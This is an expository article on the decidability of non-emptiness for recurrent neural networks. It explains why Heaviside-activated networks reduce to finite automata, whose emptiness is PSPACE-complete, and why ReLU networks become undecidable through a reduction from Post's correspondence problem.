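# Decidability of Non-Emptiness and Verification for Recurrent Neural Networks: How the Activation Function Changes the Answer

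## Recurrent networks as language recognisers, and the questions asked about them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. After the last symbol, it computes an output from the hidden state. If the output is a single number, the network can be used as a recogniser that accepts sequences whose output is at least a chosen threshold and rejects the others. The accepted sequences form a formal language, which is a set of finite words over some alphabet, so the questions that automata theorists ask about languages also apply to RNNs. The most basic question is whether the language contains any words.

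Whether a computer can answer that question depends on the activation function, the fixed function of one number that every hidden unit applies at every step. A single algorithm answers correctly for every network whose activation function is a step from 0 to 1, but no algorithm can do this for every network that uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

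### The network

The simplest design bears the name of Jeffrey Elman. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, fed the pattern of values in the hidden units back to those same units at the next step, which gave the network a memory of what it had read. In current notation the hidden state after the t-th symbol is

h(t) = f(W h(t-1) + U x(t) + b).

Here x(t) is a vector that stands for the t-th symbol, W and U are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and f is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. The starting state h(0) belongs to the description of the network. After the last symbol, at time T, an output layer computes

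y = g(v · h(T) + c),

where v is a row of weights, c is one more bias and g is an activation function that may differ from f. The computer scientist Benedikt Bollig uses the name (f, g)-RNN for such a network: f in the hidden layer, g in the output layer. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, requires every weight, every bias and the starting state to be rational, and the rest of the theory follows that convention.

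A rational number has a finite description, a numerator and a denominator in binary, so an algorithm can take a whole network with rational parameters as its input. An arbitrary real number has no such description, and its digits can encode an unlimited amount of information. *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives a construction in which real parameters store an infinite string that lists all the words of a language. If such a network may keep running for some time after its input ends, it can decide any language, including languages that no computer can decide. It therefore makes little sense to ask what an algorithm can determine about such a network.

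Letters are one-hot encoded. If the alphabet has m letters, the i-th letter becomes a vector of length m with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying U by that vector gives the i-th column of U, so each letter adds its own fixed vector to the update. The letter does not affect the matrix W that multiplies the hidden state, and the undecidability proof has to work around this restriction. With only two letters, a single number, 0 or 1, can replace the one-hot vector.

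Five activation functions matter for what follows.

| Function | Definition | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviside step | H(x) = 1 if x is at least 0, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 only |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | all numbers from 0 upward |
| Saturated-linear | x clipped to the interval from 0 to 1 | all numbers from 0 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(-x)) | strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent (tanh) | (e^(2x) - 1) / (e^(2x) + 1) | strictly between -1 and 1 |

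Authors define the Heaviside function differently at 0. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) sets H(0) = 0, for instance, but the results here do not depend on the choice. More importantly, the Heaviside, ReLU and saturated-linear functions map rational numbers to rational numbers, so a computer can follow the hidden state of such a network exactly, though the fractions may grow longer at every step. The sigmoid and tanh produce irrational values almost at once, so comparing them exactly with a threshold takes more care.

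An RNN can be thought of as an automaton whose state is the hidden state and whose transition function is the update rule. Cotterell and colleagues define RNNs this way, as systems that move between possibly infinitely many states. Most of the difficulty arises because the number of states can be infinite.

### The language of a network

The threshold language of a network with one output and a rational threshold θ is the set of nonempty words whose output is at least θ. One variant requires the output to be above θ, and another requires it to equal θ. Some of the literature uses the term "cut-point language" instead. Bollig gives the example of a spam filter. Each "letter" is an English word, the output is the probability that a message is spam, and the language contains the messages that the filter removes. The user chooses θ to balance missed spam against legitimate mail lost.

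A second example, set as an exercise in the Notre Dame notes, is the language MAJORITY, which consists of the strings of 0s and 1s with strictly more 1s than 0s. A ReLU network can recognise it with two hidden units, both starting at 0. One counts the 1s by the rule p' = ReLU(p + x), and the other counts the 0s by the rule q' = ReLU(q + 1 - x). The output ReLU(p - q) is at least 1/2 exactly when there are more 1s than 0s. Because the counters have no upper limit, the network reaches infinitely many hidden states across all inputs, although it visits only finitely many on any single input.

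### Non-emptiness

Bollig states the central problem in the following form, for any fixed pair of activation functions f and g.

**RNN-NonEmptiness(f, g)**

Input: a finite alphabet and an (f, g)-RNN over it with one output.

Question: does some nonempty word over the alphabet have an output of at least 1/2?

Each pair (f, g) defines a separate problem, so one pair may have an algorithm while another has none. The rest of the network (the number of hidden units, the weights, the biases and the starting state) varies from instance to instance. The problem takes the weights as given, whether or not they came from training. A positive theorem therefore covers every network of the relevant kind, including every trained one. A negative theorem guarantees less about practice. It implies that any proposed algorithm must fail on infinitely many networks, since a programmer could patch a finite list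 of failures by hand, but those may be networks that no training run would produce.

Fixing the threshold at 1/2 loses no generality when the output function is ReLU. For example, to replace a threshold of 3/4, we can lower the output bias c by 1/4 and leave the rest of the network unchanged. A word then scores at least 1/2 exactly when it scored at least 3/4 before. A similar shift works for every positive threshold. Every word meets a threshold of 0 or below, since a ReLU output is never negative.

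Non-emptiness matters for verification because a safety requirement usually claims that something never happens. If a network's output measures an unwanted behaviour, such as a controller issuing a forbidden command, then "no input triggers the bad output" means that the threshold language is empty. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, make the same argument for a newer family of sequence models. They call the existence of an accepted input satisfiability and treat it as the baseline problem for formal verification. In their example, the model must reject every input that contains a symbol from a suspicious set. The requirement holds if no input containing such a symbol is accepted, so checking it means searching for one that is. Bollig concludes that where non-emptiness is undecidable, most non-trivial verification tasks will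 be undecidable too.

All of the difficulty comes from the unbounded length of the input. If words have length at most 20, there are finitely many of them, because the alphabet is finite, and a computer can run the network on each, though this may take far too long. Feed-forward networks, which take one input vector of fixed size and have no loop, are also manageable in principle, even though their inputs range over all real vectors. Bollig's notes translate questions about feed-forward ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities over the real numbers, which has a decision procedure. An RNN applies one layer repeatedly, with no bound on the number of rounds, and no single formula of that logic covers all the rounds.

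### Decidable, semi-decidable, reducible

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions. It is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in the family, and undecidable otherwise. Poonen (2012) points out in *Undecidable problems* that a single question can never be undecidable in this sense. For a question about one particular network, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

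The standard undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable. If an algorithm could always decide whether a program halts, a programmer could use it to write a program P that halts on input x exactly when program number x does *not* halt on input x. P would then halt on its own number if and only if it did not halt on it. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist.

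A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem is semi-decidable because we can run the program and wait for it to stop. Non-emptiness is also semi-decidable for every pair of activation functions that a computer can evaluate exactly on rational numbers. An algorithm can list the words in order of length, run the network on each in exact arithmetic, and stop at the first output of at least 1/2. This search finds an accepted word if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever without establishing that the language is empty.

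A second search that could recognise the empty networks would solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) proves that a problem is decidable exactly when a machine can list both its yes-instances and its no-instances. To decide an instance, one runs the two listings side by side until it appears in one of them. A machine can already list the networks that accept some word, so non-emptiness is decidable exactly when a machine can also list the networks that accept nothing.

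Mathematicians usually prove a new problem undecidable by reduction rather than by repeating Turing's argument. A reduction is a computable translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The shift of the output bias above is a small example, reducing non-emptiness at threshold 3/4 to non-emptiness at threshold 1/2. If problem A reduces to problem B, an algorithm for B yields one for A, so if A is undecidable, B is too. The reduction must therefore go from the known undecidable problem to the new one. Poonen describes a classic case, in which any computer program is translated into an instance of Post's correspondence problem that has a solution exactly when the program halts. In that problem, one is given two translations of letters into bit strings and must decide whether some nonempty word comes out the same under both. It is a popular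 starting point for further reductions because it is simple to state.

### One hidden unit, two activations

A network with a single hidden unit already shows how much the activation function matters. The letters are 0 and 1, the state starts at 0, and the update is

h' = f(h/2 + x/2 - 1/4).

The network accepts a word if h is at least 1/2 at the end. (An output layer that applies ReLU to h changes nothing, since h is never negative under either activation used below. The example is therefore a proper instance of Bollig's problem.)

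If f is the Heaviside step H, then from state 0, the letter 0 gives H(-1/4) = 0 and the letter 1 gives H(1/4) = 1. From state 1, the letter 0 gives H(1/4) = 1 and the letter 1 gives H(3/4) = 1. So the unit stays at 0 until the first 1 arrives, and is at 1 from then on. The network therefore accepts exactly the words that contain a 1. This language is nonempty because it includes the one-letter word 1.

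Now keep every weight and replace the step by ReLU. After a single 1 the state is 1/4, after two it is 3/8, after three 7/16. In general n ones in a row, starting from 0, lead to

h = 1/2 - 2^-(n+1),

because each further 1 halves the distance to 1/2. The letter 0 is of no use in getting closer. From any state below 1/2 it makes the argument h/2 - 1/4 negative, and ReLU sends the state back to 0. The state at the end of a word thus depends only on how many 1s stand at its end. It approaches 1/2 and never arrives, so the language is empty.

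In this example, the three kinds of threshold language are all empty at threshold 1/2 but differ at threshold 1/4. The words with output at least 1/4 are those that end in 1, the words with output above 1/4 are those that end in 11, and the words with output equal to 1/4 are those that end in exactly one 1.

Testing finitely many words cannot show that this language is empty. With a threshold of either 1/2 or 1/2 - 2^-21, the network rejects all 1,048,574 nonempty words of length at most 19, so testing those words cannot distinguish the two cases. At length 20, the word made of twenty 1s reaches the lower threshold exactly and is accepted. Moving the threshold still closer to 1/2 makes the shortest accepted word arbitrarily long. Running the network in ordinary computer arithmetic can also give the wrong answer. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, rounding carries the state to exactly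 1/2 after 53 or 54 ones, depending on the order of the additions, and the program accepts a word that the network as defined rejects.

We can prove that this network is empty by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start and preserved by every step. Here, the invariant is that the state lies below 1/2. The starting state is below 1/2, and if h is below 1/2, then so is h/2 + 1/4. The letter 0 returns the state to 0, so every reachable state lies below 1/2. This invariant is easy to find, but the open question is whether some algorithm could find a suitable argument for every empty network.

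Switching to ReLU emptied the language in the example only because the weights stayed fixed, so the example does not show that ReLU makes networks weaker. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) looks at a standard construction, due to Marvin Minsky, that builds a Heaviside network to imitate a given finite automaton. The activation function in this construction receives only -1, 0 and 1, and it has to turn -1 into 0 and leave the other two unchanged. ReLU does the same, so it can replace the Heaviside function without any effect. With suitable weights, ReLU networks are at least as expressive as Heaviside networks, and MAJORITY shows that they can also count without limit.

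### The two theorems

Bollig gives a full proof that non-emptiness is undecidable for networks with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output, whichever of the three comparisons defines the language. Bollig then sets both main results as exercises.

**Theorem 1.** RNN-NonEmptiness(Heaviside, ReLU) is decidable.

**Theorem 2.** RNN-NonEmptiness(ReLU, ReLU) is undecidable.

The output function is the same in both, so the results differ only because of the hidden layer. The first theorem holds because a Heaviside network has finitely many hidden states and is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton. The second comes from a reduction that encodes Post's correspondence problem in the weights of a ReLU network.

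If a network accepts some word, testing every word in turn eventually finds one, so the undecidability in Theorem 2 comes entirely from networks that accept nothing. For any format of emptiness proofs, based on invariants or otherwise, that a program can check without ever approving a false proof, some ReLU network accepts no word but has no proof of this in that format. Otherwise, alternating between a search for accepted words and a search for proofs would always give an answer, contradicting Theorem 2.

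## Deciding non-emptiness for Heaviside networks

A Heaviside unit outputs 0 or 1 for any input. After the first letter, the hidden state of a network with n such units is therefore one of 2^n possible bit strings. The starting state h(0) may contain other rational numbers, so there are at most 2^n + 1 hidden states in total. Since the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the letter, the network is a deterministic finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states, a start state, some accepting states, and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and letter.

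*Neural Language Acceptors* (Šíma and Wiedermann, 1995) uses this translation to prove that networks of threshold units recognise only regular languages, the languages that finite automata accept. The translation also proves Theorem 1, because an algorithm can visit every state of a finite automaton and then stop.

### Searching a parity network

The following network has two hidden units, A and B, which both start at 0. It reads the letters 0 and 1 as a single number x.

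A' = H(A - B + x - 1/2)

B' = H(A - B + x - 3/2)

y = ReLU(A - B)

The difference A - B is 1 when the word so far contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 when the number is even. At every step, the sum A - B + x is 0, 1 or 2. Unit A switches on when the sum is 1 or 2, and unit B only when it is 2, so the new difference is 1 exactly when the sum was 1, which means that either the old difference or the letter x was 1, but not both. With threshold 1/2, the network accepts the words with an odd number of 1s.

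| Hidden state (A, B) | Next state on letter 0 | Next state on letter 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The fourth bit pattern, (0, 1), never occurs. The first and last rows differ only in their names, so merging them leaves the usual two-state parity automaton, with one state for "even" and one for "odd". A single hidden unit could not track parity, because its two values would have to stand for even and odd, and its next value would be the exclusive or of the current value and the letter. *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models* (Šíma, 2008) gives exclusive or as the standard example of a function that no single threshold unit computes.

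The general algorithm fills in a table like this one for any Heaviside network. It keeps a list of hidden states that begins with h(0). For each state on the list and each letter, it applies the update rule, computes the output at the resulting state, and adds that state to the list if it is new. It returns yes at the first output of at least 1/2, and no if it processes the whole list without finding one. The list has at most 2^n + 1 entries, so the algorithm always halts.

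On the parity network, the procedure returns yes after trying the one-letter word 1. If we ask instead whether any word has an output of at least 2, it checks three states and six transitions and returns no, which holds for words of every length.

Multiplying a Heaviside unit's rational weights and bias by their common denominator turns them into integers without changing the unit's output, which depends only on the sign of its argument. Šíma cites a classical result that integer weights of roughly n log n bits each can reproduce any threshold unit with n binary inputs, even one with irrational weights. A Heaviside network with arbitrary real weights therefore still recognises a regular language, although an algorithm could not take such weights as its input.

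The argument relies only on the step function having finitely many values, so it extends to networks that run in fixed-precision arithmetic. These networks accept exactly the regular languages, according to *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019). The argument fails if the network also has a few units with infinitely many values. *Subrecursive Neural Networks* (Šíma, 2019) reports that a Heaviside network with three extra saturated-linear units can simulate any Turing machine.

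### The output layer

The output activation g does not affect the state count. It only determines which bit patterns h are accepting, namely those with g(v · h + c) at least 1/2. The language is regular whichever patterns are accepting, but an algorithm must also be able to decide whether this inequality holds for each pattern.

With a ReLU output, this means comparing two rational numbers. A sigmoid output at threshold 1/2 is just as easy, because the sigmoid is at least 1/2 exactly when its argument is at least 0. For any other rational threshold θ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must check whether the rational number z = v · h + c is at least the irrational number ln(θ / (1 - θ)). It can compute the logarithm to more and more digits until it is clear which number is larger. This always terminates because the two numbers are never equal. If they were, e^z would be the rational number θ /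 (1 - θ), but Johann Lambert proved in the eighteenth century that e^z is irrational for every nonzero rational z, and z = 0 would require θ = 1/2. The same argument works for tanh, with e^(2z) in place of e^z.

The output takes at most 2^n values on nonempty words, so some word attains the largest value, and the search can find it. The threshold can move between two neighbouring values without changing the language. A Heaviside network therefore cannot behave like the one-unit ReLU network whose state approached 1/2 but never reached it.

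### Time, memory and the length of the shortest accepted word

For an alphabet of m letters, the search computes up to m transitions from each of up to 2^n + 1 states. With 20 hidden units there are at most about a million states, which a computer can search easily. With 300 units, the number of possible states exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Theorem 1 guarantees an answer, but the plain search may be infeasible even for a network of moderate size.

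The shortest accepted word can be long, but it has at most 2^n letters. The hidden state after each letter is one of 2^n bit patterns, so if the network accepts a word with more than 2^n letters, some pattern occurs twice. Cutting out the letters between the two occurrences gives a shorter nonempty word that ends in the same hidden state, so the network accepts that word too. Repeating the cut eventually gives an accepted word with at most 2^n letters.

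This bound allows a search that needs very little memory. A machine that can guess stores the current hidden state, guesses a letter, computes the next hidden state and overwrites the old one. A counter stops the run after 2^n letters. If the network accepts any word, some sequence of guesses finds one. The machine never stores the word, so it needs only n bits for the state, about n more for the counter, and some working space for the arithmetic. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that an ordinary machine can do the same without guessing if it uses the square of the memory. Non-emptiness for Heaviside networks with ReLU output is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes.

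The shortest word that a Heaviside network accepts can be very long. In a ring of p hidden units, each unit can copy its predecessor by the rule h' = H(predecessor - 1/2). If a single unit starts at 1 and the rest at 0, the 1 moves round the ring and returns to its starting unit every p steps. Consider a network with a one-letter alphabet and four such rings, of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7. Its output is ReLU(s - 3), where s is the number of rings whose 1 is at its starting unit, so the output is 1 when this holds for all four rings and 0 otherwise. This network has 17 hidden units, and its shortest accepted word has 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 letters. Adding rings of lengths 11 and 13 in the same way gives 41 hidden units and a shortest accepted word of 30,030 letters.

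Other designs come closer to the limit of 2^n. Šíma's 2008 tutorial lists a 1989 construction by Goles and Martínez in which n threshold units, all updating at once, take on the order of 2^(n/3) steps to reach a stable state. If the output layer accepts only in that state, the shortest accepted word is also of this length.

### The matching lower bound

Non-emptiness for Heaviside networks is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so a fast algorithm for non-emptiness would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The proof of completeness is short once we have a suitable problem to reduce from.

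In 1977, Dexter Kozen proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide, given k deterministic finite automata over the same alphabet, whether some word is accepted by all of them. A word can encode the whole history of a computation, while each automaton checks what happens in one memory cell. All the automata accept only if the history is correct in every cell.

To reduce Kozen's problem to non-emptiness, we build one Heaviside network that runs all k automata at once. It has a hidden unit for each pair (q, a), where q is a state of one of the automata and a is a letter. The unit should be on when its automaton has just entered state q by reading a. Its update rule is

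h'(q, a) = H(S + x_a - 3/2).

Here x_a is 1 if the current letter is a and 0 otherwise. S is the sum of the old values h(p, b) over all letters b and all states p from which the letter a leads to q. At the start, exactly one unit is on for each automaton. This unit pairs the start state with an arbitrary letter, which has no effect on later steps.

The rule works because each automaton always has exactly one unit on. Suppose this is true before a letter is read. Then S is 1 if the automaton's current state is a predecessor of q under a, and 0 otherwise. The argument of H is 1/2 if the current state is such a predecessor and the letter read is a, and at most -1/2 otherwise. Each automaton is deterministic and has a next state for every letter, so exactly one of its units turns on, and it is the unit for the correct next state. The argument of H is never 0, so the value of H at 0 does not matter.

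The output is ReLU(N - k + 1), where N is the number of units that are on and whose state is accepting. If all k automata accept, N is k and the output is 1. Otherwise N is at most k - 1 and the output is 0. The network therefore reaches 1/2 on exactly the nonempty words that all the automata accept. Threshold languages exclude the empty word, so it needs separate treatment. If every start state is accepting, the answer to Kozen's problem is yes, and the translation can return a fixed network that accepts some word.

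The number of hidden units is the number of letters times the total number of states, and all the weights except the biases are 0 or 1, so the translation takes polynomial time. The four rings above are an example of this translation, where each ring is an automaton over a one-letter alphabet that accepts the words whose length is a multiple of p.

Šíma and Wiedermann (1998) proved this result in *Theory of neuromata*, showing that non-emptiness is PSPACE-complete for "neuromata", their name for finite networks of threshold units that read strings. They obtained the same result for Hopfield networks, in which the weight between two units is the same in both directions. Checking emptiness is therefore no easier for Hopfield networks in the worst case, although they recognise only some of the regular languages.

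The problem also remains hard when there is no choice of input. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) studied whether a given output neuron ever fires in a circuit of threshold neurons that starts with one input neuron on and then runs by itself. In the terms used here, this is non-emptiness over a one-letter alphabet, where words differ only in length. They proved it PSPACE-complete, even when all weights come from a fixed finite set of small integers and each neuron has at most six connections.

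Kozen's problem could not have given this result directly unless NP and PSPACE are the same class, because over a one-letter alphabet the problem is in NP. A word accepted by all the automata is then determined by its length, which is short enough in binary to write down and check quickly against each automaton. Sharma and Srivastava started instead from quantified Boolean formulas, in which "there is" and "for all" alternate, and used a counter built from threshold neurons. Their result depends on the loops, since simulating a circuit without loops takes only polynomial time.

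### Real-valued inputs

Many recurrent networks read measurements rather than letters. Bollig also defines threshold languages for this case, as sets of sequences of real vectors. Each step has infinitely many possible inputs, so the search cannot try them one by one, but the hidden state is still a string of n bits after the first step.

Given two hidden states h and h', the search therefore checks instead whether some input vector x takes the network from h to h'. Such an input exists exactly when some x satisfies the following conditions for every unit i.

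- If h'_i = 1, then (W h + U x + b)_i is at least 0.
- If h'_i = 0, then (W h + U x + b)_i is below 0.

Since h is known, these are n linear inequalities in the coordinates of x. Linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time, and Bollig uses it in the same way for feed-forward networks without non-linear activations. To handle the strict inequalities, we replace "below 0" with "at most -s", require s to be at most 1, and maximise s. The original system has a solution exactly when the maximum is positive.

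With these transitions, the search proceeds as before. If it finds an accepting state, the solutions of the linear programs along the path give a rational-valued input sequence that the network accepts. The memory bound still holds, because a nondeterministic machine can guess the next bit pattern and check it with a linear program.

In the one-unit network from the introduction, h' = H(h/2 + x/2 - 1/4), the unit stayed on once it switched on, because x could only be 0 or 1. If x may be any real number, the unit switches on when x is at least 1/2 and off when x is below -1/2.

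In principle, each state could now have 2^n successors, but if the input is a single real number, it has at most n + 1. Each unit changes its value at no more than one point on the line, and n such points divide the line into at most n + 1 parts.

Limits on individual inputs, such as a sensor range of 0 to 10, only add linear inequalities. But a limit can also link consecutive inputs. If a reading may differ from the previous one by at most 1, the system has to store the previous reading, which is a real number, so the finite-state argument no longer applies.

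### From automata back to networks

Conversely, every finite automaton is equivalent to some Heaviside network. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced networks of threshold neurons in 1943, and Stephen Kleene's 1956 study of what they can recognise gave rise to the notion of a regular language. The usual construction of a network from an automaton is Minsky's, from 1954. It is the network from the lower-bound proof with only one automaton, so it has one hidden unit for each pair of state and letter. The version in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* has a bias of -1 instead of -3/2, which works because the step function there is 0 at 0.

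The current letter cannot change the matrix W, so Minsky's construction pairs states with letters. It puts the transition rules for all letters into W, in separate rows, and the current letter enables only its own rows.

For the parity automaton this gives four units, (even, 0), (odd, 0), (even, 1) and (odd, 1), twice as many as the network above needs. In general, Minsky's construction uses mq units for an automaton with q states and m letters. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) reports that Dewdney reduced the number to the order of m q^(3/4) in 1977, and Indyk to the order of m √q in 1995. For 10,000 states and two letters, Minsky's construction takes 20,000 units, while m √q is 200, though the later bounds hide constant factors. The networks with about √q units are also slower. According to Šíma, they update four times for each input bit, whereas Minsky's updates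 once.

A counting argument shows that the number of units cannot fall much further. Over two letters, automata with q states recognise about 2^(q log q) different languages, up to a constant factor in the exponent. There are about 2^(n²) different threshold functions of n binary inputs, so n units can form about 2^(n³) networks. To cover all the automata, n must be at least on the order of (q log q)^(1/3), the lower bound Alon, Dewdney and Ott published in 1991. If the weights are integers of size polynomial in n, each takes only about log n bits, so there are about 2^(n² log n) networks and the bound rises to √q. Horne and Hush obtained √q in 1996 without restricting the weights, for networks that make at most about log q updates per letter. Their result covers the networks of Theorem 1, which make one update per letter.

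These bounds concern the worst case. A network with n units can have up to 2^n states, and some useful languages need exponentially fewer units than states. Correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth were the first family known to allow this compression, and *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* extends the result to a wider class. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* shows that if the network must also give a probability for each possible next letter, the number of units has to grow in proportion to the number of states for some automata, because each state may have its own unrelated probabilities.

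Regular expressions, the search patterns familiar from text editors, translate into smaller networks. In their 1995 report, Šíma and Wiedermann build a network with about as many units as the expression has symbols. Each 0 or 1 in the expression has its own unit, which switches on when the current letter matches and at least one unit that may come before it was on. Several units can be on at once, so the network follows all possible matches in parallel. A deterministic automaton for the same expression may need exponentially many states. Šíma and Wiedermann also show that no construction can do better in general. They give expressions of length proportional to n for which any network must be in a different state after each of 2^n - 1 beginnings of words, which takes about n binary units.

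### Equivalence, inclusion and behaviour over time

Because a Heaviside network is a finite automaton, many other questions about it are also decidable. To test whether two networks accept the same words, we can run them side by side on the same letters, as one network with n₁ + n₂ hidden units, and search for a reachable state in which one accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the networks are equivalent. For inclusion, we search only for states in which the first network accepts and the second rejects. Šíma and Wiedermann noted in 1998 that equivalence is also PSPACE-complete. It is at least as hard as non-emptiness, because a network accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that rejects every word.

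Requirements on a controller often concern its behaviour over time. In an example of Bollig's, a variable that reaches a critical threshold must soon fall back below it. A controller may run indefinitely, so such a requirement is about infinite input sequences. Büchi automata are finite automata that read infinite sequences, or words, and accept a word if some run on it visits a final state infinitely often.

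To check the requirement, one first builds a Büchi automaton for the sequences that violate it, using a standard translation from temporal logic. The automaton then runs alongside the network, and its transitions can depend on the network's output at any step because the hidden state determines that output. A violation exists exactly when the combined system can reach a loop that passes through a final state. Finding such a loop takes time linear in the number of combined states and transitions, and the loop describes an infinite input on which the controller fails.

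## Undecidability for ReLU networks by encoding Post's correspondence problem

A ReLU unit can hold any non-negative number, so it can store a string of bits as the binary digits of a fraction. Adding a bit to the string takes one multiplication and one addition, which an RNN can do at every step. The proof of Theorem 2 builds a network that computes two strings from the same input word and tests whether they are equal. Deciding whether any nonempty word makes two such strings equal is Post's correspondence problem (PCP), the undecidable problem described in the introduction.

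Bollig's proof first translates PCP into a question about probabilistic finite automata, whose transitions are random, and then translates these automata into networks. Translating PCP directly into networks gives smaller networks, but the route through automata is still useful because it extends to networks several stronger results about automata proved since the 1960s.

### Post's correspondence problem

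Each of the two translations in a PCP instance assigns every letter a string of bits, called a code, and translates a word by joining the codes of its letters. The running example has two letters.

| Letter | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 11 |
| b | 11 | 1 |

The word ab becomes 1 followed by 11 under the first translation, and 11 followed by 1 under the second. Both give 111, so the answer for this instance is yes. If we remove the letter b, the answer becomes no, because the second translation of any word is then twice as long as the first.

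Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm answers the question for every instance. Given a computer program, one can choose the codes so that a common translation must spell out the successive states of the program's memory. As the word grows, one translation runs one memory state ahead of the other. The two can agree only if each state follows correctly from the one before, and they can end together only if the program halts. Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that the problem is undecidable even for instances with five letters. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, found an error in that proof and repaired it by lengthening one pair of codes.

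The reduction to automata needs every code to begin with 1. We can ensure this by replacing each 0 in the codes with 10 and each 1 with 11. This doubles the length of the codes, but two translations are equal afterwards exactly when they were equal before. The codes in the running example already begin with 1.

### Storing a string in a probability

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) has finitely many states, some of them accepting. For each state and letter, each possible next state has a rational probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The value of a word is the probability that the automaton is in an accepting state after reading it. This value is a rational number that can be calculated exactly by multiplying matrices.

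The main component of the proof is an automaton that reads bits and has two states, "low" and "high". It starts in the low state, and only the high state is accepting. When it reads a 1, it moves from low to high with probability 1/2, and if it is already in the high state, it stays there. When it reads a 0, it moves from high to low with probability 1/2, and if it is already in the low state, it stays there. If p is the probability of being in the high state, reading a 0 changes p to p/2, and reading a 1 changes p to p/2 + 1/2.

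In binary, halving a fraction shifts its digits one place to the right, and adding 1/2 puts a 1 in the first place after the point. After the bits u₁, u₂, …, u_k, the value is therefore the binary fraction 0.u_k…u₂u₁, which contains the whole string in reverse. The strings 1 and 01 both give 1/2, because a zero at the end of a fraction makes no difference. If all strings begin with 1, their fractions end in 1, so different strings have different values.

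An automaton can also process a whole code in one step. Let k be the length of a letter's code, and let r be the binary fraction formed by the code in reverse. Reading the letter should change p to

p' = 2^-k p + r.

To achieve this, the automaton moves from the low state to the high state with probability r and stays in the high state with probability r + 2^-k. In the running example, the code 1 has k = 1 and r = 1/2, and the code 11 has k = 2 and r = 3/4. After the letter a, the automaton for the first translation has the value 1/2 and the one for the second has the value 3/4. Both translations of ab are 111, so the two automata have the same value after ab. The first value is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 = 7/8, and the second is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 = 7/8.

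### Comparing the two strings

Let p₁ and p₂ be the values that a word has under the two translations. Bollig combines the two automata into one, which tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them. If it chooses the automaton for the second translation, it swaps the accepting and non-accepting states. The value of the combined automaton is

q = p₁/2 + (1 - p₂)/2 = 1/2 + (p₁ - p₂)/2.

This equals 1/2 exactly when the two translations agree. In the running example, q is 3/8 for the word a, 5/8 for b, and 1/2 for ab. An algorithm that could decide whether a PFA gives some nonempty word a value of exactly 1/2 would therefore solve PCP.

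The word b has a value above 1/2 without being a solution, so this automaton does not yet settle the question for "at least". The next step comes from Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010), in *Probabilistic Automata on Finite words*. We run two independent copies of the combined automaton on the same word, and accept if the first copy accepts and the second does not. The new value is

q(1 - q) = 1/4 - (p₁ - p₂)²/4,

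which is 1/4 if the translations agree and smaller otherwise. Both a and b now have the value 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64, while ab has 16/64. Some nonempty word has a value of at least 1/4 exactly when the PCP instance has a solution.

No word has a value above 1/4, so to handle the strict comparison, we also add a small probability that shrinks with the length of the word. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) explains this method in detail. Let K be the length of the longest code. After n letters, p₁ and p₂ are multiples of 2^-Kn, so if they differ, the square of their difference is at least 4^-Kn.

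The new automaton starts the previous one with probability 1/2. With probability 1/8 it starts instead in an extra accepting state, and with the remaining probability 3/8 it rejects. Each letter keeps it in the extra state with probability 4^-K and otherwise makes it reject for good. The value after n letters is

1/8 - (p₁ - p₂)²/8 + 4^-Kn/8.

If the translations differ, the last term can at most cancel the middle one, so the value is at most 1/8. If they agree, the value is above 1/8. With K = 2, the word a has the value exactly 1/8, so it fails the strict test, while ab has the value 1/8 + 1/2048.

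Rote points out that a 2017 note by Nathanaël Fijalkow omits this step. Fijalkow infers that the problem for "above" is undecidable because the problems for "at least" and "equal" are. The automaton with the value q(1 - q) gives a counterexample. At threshold 1/4, "at least" and "equal" are both undecidable for such automata, but "above" is decidable because the answer is always no.

### Origins of the proof

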